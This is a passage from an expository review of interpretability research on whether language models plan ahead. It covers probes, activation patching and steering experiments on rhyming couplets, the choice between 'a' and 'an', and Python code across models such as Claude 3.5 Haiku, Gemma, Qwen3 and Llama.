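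The myopia gap is also an average over all tokens. If a model plans the last word of each line of a poem but chooses almost every other word without planning, this will barely affect the average. A small gap is good evidence that most tokens don't need preparation, but it is weak evidence that no tokens need it.

### Features that seem useless

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify a third reason, which they call *circuit sharing*, why a network might compute something that isn't needed to predict the next token. The network uses the same weights at every position, so it may carry out a computation that is useful at one position at others where it serves no purpose.

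They illustrate this with a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the contents of squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next, though less accurately than for squares that matter. To find out why, the researchers retrained the model and measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing the squares. For the irrelevant squares, the 95 percent confidence intervals were −4.69 to 2.74 for the effect on the next prediction, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. Some information about the future or the wider situation may therefore be present only because the same weights produce it everywhere.

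Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models hardly pre-cache, although the two studies used different texts and architectures. Grammar doesn't seem to explain the gap, because probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from the myopic and ordinary models. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracked how far into the original story the current token was.

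Part of the gap may come from copying. When a story introduces Lily Brown and later mentions Lily again, a network can predict "Brown" by finding what followed "Lily" the first time. To do this, it must have recorded at "Brown" that the previous word was "Lily". This record may not help predict what comes after "Brown", so it is a form of pre-caching. But the record is more like an index entry than a plan, because the network has not chosen what to write.

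### Does looking ahead depend on preparation?

If pre-caching explains why future tokens are decodable, the features that mainly affect later predictions should also be the most useful for decoding those tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Google's Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features.

They removed one feature at position $i$ and measured how much the model's prediction of each later token changed. If $d_j$ is the change for token $j$, the feature's score is

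$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.20 and the three after it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the later changes add up to 0.10 and $Q$ is 0.5. This means the feature mainly affects the next prediction. A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching.

The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions these maps used. Features with higher $Q$ scores tended to match less closely at every distance, so the maps relied more on features that helped predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning as the source of look-ahead.

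The result supports breadcrumbs as an explanation of why probes like those in *Future Lens* work, but it is weaker evidence against planning. A plan that shapes the words leading up to its goal will often be useful immediately. For example, the representation of "accountant" that makes a model write "an" changes the next token, so it could receive a low $Q$ score even though it meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan.

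The correlation also covers a large number of features. If only a few of them represent planned words, they would hardly affect it.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives?

Some tasks may require more planning than others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an invented grammar and on a path-finding puzzle. A simplified version of the puzzle might look like this:

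1 5, 7 2, 4 9, 1 4, 9 2, 5 7:

Each pair is a connection, and the model has to find a path from 1 to 2. It can write "1 5 7 2" or "1 4 9 2". The real puzzles contain more connections, including a decoy path, and their solutions are four or six numbers long.

A probe might learn to solve the puzzle itself, so the researchers instead trained networks to compress the hidden states over the whole prompt into a single code, and the final state before each later token into another. They then measured the *mutual information* between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

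$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the codes are independent, and one bit if they always match and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The estimates depend on how well the compression works, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within the same experiment.

For the invented grammar, the hidden states over the prompt were most informative about the first token the model wrote. For the token ten positions later, the mutual information was about a fifth as high. On the path-finding puzzles, it remained fairly high for later steps. When the paths were shorter, the prompt's hidden states were even more informative about the second intermediate number than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

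This pattern could also appear without any planning. The prompt's hidden states contain information about the connections, and the model uses those connections when it writes each number. The prompt's states and the later states would therefore share information even if the model chose each number only when writing it. In this puzzle, the model can also find numbers next to the goal by looking for connections that contain 2, without searching for a whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning.

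Their second experiment avoids part of this problem. For puzzles the model had solved, they compared how much the prompt's hidden states revealed about the correct path it hadn't chosen and about the decoy. With ordinary training, the mutual information was 7.6 times as high for the unused correct path as for the decoy on short puzzles, and 1.45 times as high on long ones. The model must have been doing more than storing all the connections equally well.

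This does not show that the model compared the two correct paths and picked one. Both lead to the goal, so a network that attended more to connections near the goal would represent both better than the decoy. An experimenter could test for a choice by strengthening the representation of the unused path and checking whether the model switched to it from the first step.

### Why the training method may matter

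The path-finding puzzle also illustrates an argument that ordinary training gives models too little reason to plan. In this training, called *teacher forcing*, the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever it would have written itself. In the example above, choosing 5 after 1 requires some idea of where the path leads. But once the training text supplies the 5, the model can predict 7 just by finding the connection "5 7". Most later steps become easy, and the model never has to deal with the consequences of a bad first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this kind of criticism in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Rofin and colleagues cite that paper for synthetic tasks in which models trained this way represented only what the next token required.

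Under teacher forcing, errors in predicting later words still change what the model learns to compute at earlier positions, which is why pre-caching develops. These errors can't train the model to write a different earlier word, because the training text fixes the words. But a model can still learn to anticipate a noun before choosing "a" or "an", since the people who wrote the training text usually knew which noun was coming.

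One proposed remedy is to train models to predict several future tokens at once. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 60 to 85 percent on the longer puzzles but lowered it from 92 to 88 percent on the shorter ones. Its effects on their measures of planning were small and inconsistent.

Reinforcement learning might encourage planning more strongly. The model writes a complete reply, and training makes similar replies more or less likely depending on a reward, such as whether the final answer was right. The reward affects the probability of the first word as well as the last, so a model can learn to prefer openings that tend to lead to good endings. This argument is plausible, but none of the experiments in this section compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues found that reply length was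 easier to predict in chat models than in base models, but that might reflect either better planning or more uniform replies.

### What a successful probe can establish

A probe shows that information is available at a particular position, which is enough for some purposes. Dong and colleagues suggest using predictions of reply length to allocate computing power, and predictions of errors to trigger a check before the model finishes. Neither use requires knowing whether the model planned its reply, as long as the predictions remain accurate on new prompts.

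Attempts to measure intentions more generally have had weaker results. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) proposed several measures of a model's state before it answers and tested them on 200 maths problems. The main measure, the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, poorly predicted which problems the model would solve. A linear probe for whether the answer would be correct scored 0.65 (0.5 is chance) when the model reasoned in writing and 0.56 when it answered directly. The 0.56 score could easily be luck.

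Before treating a decoded property as a choice the model has made, an experimenter would also have to show that the property wasn't just predictable from the prompt. Dong and colleagues always used the model's most probable reply, so each prompt had only one possible label. A probe could learn to predict that label from the prompt even if the model hadn't settled anything by the end of the prompt. The same concern applies to probes that predict a model's answer before it writes any reasoning.

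Sampling many replies to the same prompt would help show when a model chooses what to write. Suppose it writes about a fox in 50 of 100 stories and an owl in the other 50. As with the silently chosen fruit, the hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same every time, so they can't contain the choice. An experimenter could find where in each story a probe first predicts the animal, and give the same unfinished stories to a separate model as a baseline. If the separate model guesses "fox" just as early, perhaps because the story has mentioned a bushy red tail, the visible text explains the prediction. If only the probe succeeds, the writing model may have chosen a fox before the text makes that obvious. Replacing the hidden states at that point would show whether they affect the rest of the story.

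A failed probe is not strong evidence of improvisation either, because the model might store its choice at another position or in a form the probe can't read.

Animals in short stories make it difficult to test for planning, because many different animals could fit the same sentence. Rhyming couplets are more promising, because probes can often decode the coming rhyme, and a line that has to end in a particular word usually needs some preparation.

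## Changing the rhyme before the line is written

The two lines of a rhyming couplet end in words that sound alike. Once a model has written the first line, we know roughly where the second should end and on what sound, but nearly every other word is open. The model could write most of the line freely and find a rhyme near the end, or it could choose the last word at the line break and write a line that leads up to it. To test which it does, researchers change the hidden states at the end of the first line, before the model writes the second, and see which words in the second line change.

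### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model took the most probable token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

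To find out where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, this is a second network with a large dictionary of features, 30 million in this case, but it imitates what the model's feedforward blocks compute instead of rebuilding a hidden state. This lets researchers trace how one feature activates another and, for a single prompt, draw a diagram that runs back from an output word to the features and tokens that contributed to it. Because the diagram describes the transcoder rather than Haiku, they checked the main steps by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

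Important parts of the diagram led back to the line break, which is a token of its own (the *newline*). There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promoted parts of these words, such as the "ab" sound they share with "grab". The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for rhyme and meaning coming together at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

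Changing these features at the newline strongly affected the probability of the last word. The researchers then repeated one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only at the newline. If a feature simply promoted its own word, the intervention should work best immediately before the last word, where little can interfere with it. In Haiku, the intervention had no effect there, so the model seems to use this information from one particular position.

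The researchers next examined the words between the newline and the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the newline also contributed to the word "like", by activating features that usually come before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to wording that suited the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same representation therefore affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, as forward and backward planning require.

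Lindsey and colleagues also added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", but the earlier words in each prepare for the last one. In a limerick about a bot named Claude, however, the model continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words hardly prepare for "green". One line that the researchers count as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may partly represent the animal rather than the word.

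Suppressing a word is better evidence about the model's own plans than adding one, but it requires a feature for the planned word, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they looked at. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. The experiment doesn't show how often each explanation is true. They also say that their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample. The carrot couplet is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a line of verse, but not that it usually does.

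### Steering 23 open models

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's hidden states, and training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing power. Maar and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs less, and ran it on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

They chose ten rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to calculate steering vectors and 20 to test them. Let $\bar{x}_A$ be the average hidden state, at one layer and position, over first lines that end in rhyme $A$, and $\bar{x}_B$ the same average for rhyme $B$. The vector for changing $A$ to $B$ is

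$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

They added this vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote 50 versions of the second line for each test line. For example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it from "-ing" to "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

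Applying the vector at the best layer and position for each pair of rhymes made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The clear exceptions were base models that rhymed badly even without it. In the most capable models, a few example lines, or even one pair, were enough to calculate a working vector.

To see whether the earlier words also changed, Maar and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the second line. One measure counts the tokens at which the most probable next word changes. Another uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

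$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without steering and $q(t)$ is its probability with steering. If a model gives two words probabilities of 90 and 10 percent without steering, and 20 and 80 percent with it, the divergence is about 1.15. The researchers counted a token as strongly affected if its divergence was above 1. In one line from Gemma 3 27B that began with "Now", steering changed the most probable second word from "it" to "all", but the divergence first exceeded 1 at a later comma.

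Steering could change the words in a line without making them lead to the new rhyme, so the researchers also used the fill-in test described earlier, in which the model sees only the second line, without its last word, and completes it. All 23 models filled in the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as their ordinary lines led to the original one.

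Maar and colleagues conclude from this that all these models plan implicitly, including those with 1 billion parameters. The result shows that rhymes affect the words before them, but it doesn't show how far ahead the models plan. In the example above, "bathed in a golden" prepares for "light", but the model could have written "Soaring above" before it had selected any ending. A model that selects a rhyme three or four words early would also pass the fill-in test.

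Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. As with patching, this is close to changing the word itself, so success at the newline is better evidence of preparation. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

A sparse feature in Gemma 2 9B fits this pattern. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the newline after a first line ending in that rhyme. It is inactive at the newline after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words but not at the newline, and steering that model at the newline failed.

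### Present at the line break, but rarely used

Ma and Rui compared the information in hidden states at the newline with the effects of those states. To measure the information, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the model's upcoming rhyme word, and tested them on 200 more. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better in ordinary text than guessing from word frequencies, but they did much better in couplets, particularly at the last word of the first line and at the newline.

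Ma and Rui compared the newline with the first token of the second line to see whether the newline was special. In Gemma 3, the probes' accuracy advantage at the newline rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest ones. On their own, the probe results suggest that large models in general plan their rhymes at the line break.

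Activation patching gives different results. Ma and Rui paired prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by the opening words "and hoped that". They ran the first prompt, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the second, and counted how often the line ended in a rhyme for "fear". In one successful case, the line became "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each.

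The table shows how often the line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The Qwen and Llama models in the table have rhyme information at the newline, but it has almost no effect on what they write. The newline probably just picks up the sound by attending to the last word. Hanna and Ameisen found the same pattern for animals in stories, where probing detected information about the animal but patching it had little effect on the output.

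In Gemma 3 27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline. When Ma and Rui patched single layers, the last word's effect was strong in the early layers and fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. The newline's effect rose at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63 percent of lines took the new rhyme. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent and the figure for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. In a steering experiment with many more prompts, the same shift occurred at the same depth, and 85 to 95 percent of lines took the new rhyme.

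Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of these give 95 to 99 percent of their attention to the last word of the first line. Patching any single head had no effect. To test the five together, the researchers changed only the state at the last word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run, and 57 percent of the lines used the new rhyme, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state at the newline. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

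This is unusually precise evidence that information has moved to the newline before the model uses it. It is less clear that the model has chosen a rhyming word by then. The heads could be carrying only the sound of the last word, which the model uses later to find a rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their result fits either explanation.

Gemma 3 27B could also rhyme when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the newline, because those tokens could still attend to the last word of the first line. It could rhyme when they blocked only that word, too, but not when they blocked both. Its lines led up to their rhymes best when neither was blocked, so both positions seem to contribute.

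Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B does, according to Maar and colleagues, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. Ma and Rui describe Gemma 3 27B as the only model with this behaviour, but they didn't test the Gemma 2 family. Something in the architecture or training of certain Gemma models may be responsible, and Haiku may share it. The models in all these couplet experiments came out in 2024 and 2025. Since size doesn't predict the behaviour even among them, it would be risky to infer from them whether the frontier models of 2026 have it.

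### Does the new line suit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had a larger Qwen model write couplets on 43 topics, kept the 985 first lines, and had each smaller model add a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent when matching vowels also counted, as in "craze" and "page".

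They then traced where the rhymes came from, using transcoders that each imitate a single feedforward block. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model followed the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a planned ending when it started the second line. Partway through, features for being near the end of a line of poetry became active. These caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward the rhyme features from there, which stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

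A model working like this starts preparing for the rhyme only a few words before the end of the line. Haiku, by contrast, seems to have written the whole line towards a word it had already chosen, "rabbit".

To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the existing rhyme by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 percent of the new lines ended in the new rhyme. This is a fairly large effect, since these models often fail to rhyme even without intervention, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

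Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but the changed words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. The researchers removed the last word from two second lines, one written under steering and one written normally, then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish both. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it, but it did about equally well with both lines. Without steering, the model finished the steered line with the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases.

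This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, whose models included the Qwen3 family and who found that steered lines did lead to their new rhymes. A difference between the tests could explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before the model filled in the last word, so the only clue to the rhyme was in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. In their runs with steering, the vector already favoured the new rhyme, and in those without it, the first line favoured the old one. A weak hint in the second line could therefore affect the result in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's.

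The interventions also differ. Maar and colleagues steered with a difference between average hidden states, which contains everything that distinguishes lines with one rhyme from lines with another, including some of the vocabulary that tends to go with it. Their steering may therefore have changed more than the rhyme plan. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that a set of rules had identified as rhyme features, and the rules were strict enough to miss many of them. In Qwen3, the sound "-ayed" may also be split between one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant, so it is easy to change only half of a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen may therefore have changed only part of the rhyme plan.

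On both accounts, Qwen3 appears to prepare only weakly or only a short way ahead. The larger models did slightly better on Hanna and Ameisen's test. Some of their couplets involved features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night", but these features covered a phrase, not a whole line. Some of these couplets might count as planned under Nainani and colleagues' looser definition but not under Hanna and Ameisen's.

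### Two verdicts on Gemma 2 2B

Two studies of Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's smallest open models, appear to contradict each other directly. Nainani and colleagues tested it on the kind of poem for which Haiku appears to plan, and concluded that it improvises. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reports that the same model commits early to its rhyme and never corrects it. He calls this pattern *prolepsis*, in which certain attention heads carry an early decision through to the output and no later layer reverses it.

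Jacopin used four-line poems whose ending the model has to supply. The prompt for one poem ends with "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Using a cross-layer transcoder, he suppressed features for words such as "out" and added a feature for "around", at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005 percent at almost every position, but jumped to 46 percent when he intervened at the last token of the prompt.

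In the first version of the paper, Jacopin treated this as a replication of the Haiku result, which also had a sharp peak at one position. In a corrected version from July 2026, he points out that Haiku's peak is at the newline, before the line begins, while Gemma 2 2B's is at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the rhyme. He adds that in further experiments, which he plans to report separately, changing the newline had no effect in Gemma 2 2B, even when it wrote the whole last line.

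With that correction, the two verdicts largely agree. Jacopin's feature works only just before the rhyme is due, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen's definition would also exclude the result. Jacopin uses "early" to mean that, within a single forward pass, the middle layers favour a word and the last layers don't overturn it. A model could do this at every token without planning even one word ahead.

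The way he selected features also makes the peak less surprising. He looked for features whose direction matches the vector for a particular word, such as "around". Adding such a feature just before the model makes its prediction should raise the probability of "around" whether or not the model plans. Even so, the effect was usually small. The last position was the most effective one in 95 of the 136 combinations of prompt and replacement rhyme he tried, but the added word reached a probability of 10 percent in only nine.

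Jacopin added a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength of the original one, and the output didn't change. He takes this as evidence that nothing corrects the decision. But Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so few remained in which a correction could take effect. Jacopin acknowledges that networks of this type may rarely reverse a strong prediction in their last layers, whatever the task. To test whether a rhyme resists correction in the sense that matters for planning, an experimenter would have to make it less suitable in the middle of the line and see whether the model still used it.

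The paper also reports that six other methods, including steering with average differences and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme, and that only the cross-layer transcoder revealed the decision. For those six, Jacopin counted a success only if the target word became the model's first choice, and he didn't suppress the original rhyme. With the transcoder, he suppressed the original rhyme and counted any rise in the target word's probability. He gives both differences as reasons for the failures. He also applied the other methods at the end of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues got average differences to work in other models by adding them at the end of the first line.

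Some of the disagreement could still be real, since the tools detect different things. Jacopin found that features in his smaller dictionary could separate "-air" from "-out" but not "chair" from "stair". If the model plans a sound, a search for features that promote one particular word could miss the plan. The prompt also matters. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but rhymed 78 percent of the time when he put a finished couplet first. An experiment with a prompt that doesn't make the model rhyme will find no plan for a rhyme, even if the model can form one with a better prompt.

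The present evidence suggests that Gemma 2 2B improvises its couplets rather than planning them. The strongest reason to think so is Jacopin's own finding that the newline has no effect, although he has only summarised the experiments behind it.

### Two candidates at once

Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. If they were about equally strong, the model had settled only the rhyme sound by then and had not yet chosen between the two words.

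As with the silently chosen fruit, sampling many second lines from the same first line would show how much the final word varies. If nearly all of them ended in "rabbit", "habit" would be only a fallback. The published line doesn't show how close the alternatives were, because the researchers took the most probable token at each step.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues suggests that in smaller models the rhyme word is often not fixed before the second line is written. They had Claude write 20 couplets each for "night" and "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the word. They tested these first lines on Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B and kept the handful that led to the intended word at least 80 percent of the time. When they used these to steer at the newline from one word to the other, the probability of a given word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50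 in Gemma 3 27B. They report that steering had a larger effect on whole families of rhymes. The experiment they describe used only one test line, but the result fits the idea that the newline in these models represents the rhyme sound more strongly than a specific word.

In that case, the model may settle on the rhyme word through the text it writes. The "rabbit" features make "like" more probable, while other wording suits "habit", so whichever token the program samples makes the line favour one ending. After "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" is hardly possible, whatever the newline contains, because the written words would now keep the model to its choice.

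An experimenter could find out when this happens by suppressing "rabbit" at different stages. For example, after the model has written "His hunger was like", the experimenter could change the cached entry for the newline, which would affect only the words still to come, and sample the rest of the line. If the line still ends in "rabbit" as often as it does without the change, the words already written are enough to produce that ending. If "rabbit" becomes much less common, the model is still relying on what it stored at the line break.

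The forced-word test suggested earlier for "an accountant" would also work here. The line could be forced to open with "His hunger was a", which leads more naturally to "habit" than to "rabbit". If the model still often ended the line with "rabbit", but not when "rabbit" was suppressed at the newline, that would be evidence of persistence, which none of the couplet experiments has tested.

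## Planning within phrases and computer code

A model writing a couplet can put almost anything before the rhyme, so it is hard to tell whether it chose the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. Some texts leave much less freedom. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In a computer program, a single comma or bracket can determine whether the rest of the line works. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on sentences like the accountant example, and Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on Python programs. The grammar tests give the clearest evidence so far of backward planning in open models.

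### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen collected descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which take "an". Each prompt began with a completed example to show the model the format. In a second task, the model had to continue sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there" with "is" or "are" before giving the number. In a third, it had to choose "el" or "la" before giving a Spanish noun.

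A model that always writes "a" will be right for most English nouns, so the useful measure is recall for the rarer word, meaning how often the model writes "an" when "an" is needed.

| Qwen3 model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 0% | Close to 0% |
| 4B | Between the smaller and larger models | Just below 50% |
| 8B | Higher than 4B, but below 80% | 100% |
| 14B | Above 80% | 100% |

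The small models could do the arithmetic, but they didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Supplying the wrong word is also the first half of the forced-word test suggested earlier for "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually continued with a word that fit the wrong one. After "is", for example, it tended to write "1" even when the answer was a larger number. After the wrong article, even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Models therefore sometimes write the planned noun despite the wrong article, but the experiment doesn't show whether they kept their earlier choice or worked out the noun again from the description.

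### Removing and boosting the planned word

To test whether the noun affects the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at "is", before the model had written the article or the noun. They selected a feature if it promoted the planned noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. They set these features to zero where the model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

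Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs to anticipate the noun only when it should write "an". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models can use the noun to choose the article. Their errors seem to arise earlier, in representing the noun, since far fewer features for the planned noun were active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

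When the control described earlier blocked indirect effects, boosting the noun was about as likely to lower the probability of the correct article as to raise it. A direct link from noun to article therefore can't explain the improvement.

The Spanish results were much weaker. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60 percent, and changing the planned-noun features had little effect. The researchers found few such features in the Spanish prompts and suggest that Qwen3 may be less capable in Spanish.

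### Is "an accountant" a single phrase?

A sceptic might say that the model has stored "an accountant" as one two-token phrase. It would then just be starting that phrase when it writes "an", without using the noun to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be stored as a unit. The reply is reasonable, although "there is 1" is itself a common phrase.

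Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, offer a stronger reply by using invented words. They first found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words taking "a" from words taking "an". It follows sound rather than spelling, since it correctly classified nearly all of the words whose first letter suggests the wrong article, such as "hour" and "university". They then invented 500 tokens for each of three small models and varied how far each token's vector pointed in that direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing an invented token, with the translation starting "I saw". As the token's vector moved towards the "an" side, the models mostly switched from "a" to "an". They couldn't have memorised phrases containing invented words, so they must have learned a general rule. However,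 the token was already in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can apply the rule to a noun that hasn't yet appeared.

A second experiment used ordinary text in which the noun had not yet appeared. Kim and Lee trained a map from the hidden state just before the article to the model's prediction for the word after the article. The map's top five predictions included the true word about 90 percent of the time. Shifting the hidden state along the sound direction reversed 84 to 90 percent of article choices at the best layer. The figure was 86 percent in Llama 3.3 70B, 75 percent in a French model and 66 percent in an Italian one. The weak Spanish results therefore probably reflect Qwen3 rather than a general difficulty with articles in Romance languages.

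These figures come from favourable examples, because the researchers kept only cases where the model's first choice matched both the article and the next word. This selection also explains why models of 1 to 3 billion parameters did so well even though the smallest Qwen3 models never wrote "an". The steering worked only in the last layers, where the network is about to output the article, so it may have partly raised the probability of "an" directly. The experiment has no control like Hanna and Ameisen's to rule this out.

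### Steering a story towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the features for particular upcoming words, which they had found in some couplets, while the models continued fragments of children's stories, to see whether the earlier words would change to suit the boosted one. In one story, a girl sees a cat and, without boosting, starts to follow it. With the feature for "night" boosted, the model wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

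Too strong a boost just made the model repeat the word. The researchers therefore counted an output as a full success only if it contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point and included earlier words that had changed to suit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions only about 10 percent of the time. Phrases like "in the night" might also come from a feature that promotes a familiar word sequence. Hanna and Ameisen describe their uncertainty as high.

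They also boosted the planned-noun features from the article task in similar stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as more evidence that the noun features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that the link from noun to article works mainly when the sentence already calls for an article.

### A search for plans in Python

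Nainani and colleagues wanted to find plans without deciding in advance which word to look for. They used 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B had solved. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt gives over 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip). Testing each one would take too long, so they narrowed the search in five steps:

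1. Find a small set of features that together account for at least 60 percent of the model's prediction of the next token. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep those that promote a token the model writes later, and group together features at the same layer and position that promote the same token. A group contains about 50 on average.
3. Suppress each group at several strengths and let the model write again. The group remains a candidate if it meets the *precursor influence* test described earlier and the output still makes sense.
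4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest position at which suppression removes the later token.
5. Check the remaining features just before the later token is due. If they affect it only then, count this as improvisation.

In one problem, the model has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. It has already written `return sorted(marks` and normally continues with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` refers to the second value. Using the procedure, the researchers found that features promoting "1" were already active at "sorted", eleven tokens before the model wrote the "1". When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma.

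The shorter program, `return sorted(marks)`, runs without error but sorts by subject. For the first test, it puts English (88) first, whereas the correct answer begins with social sciences (82). According to Nainani and colleagues, the model writes the comma because the program will need the "1" later.

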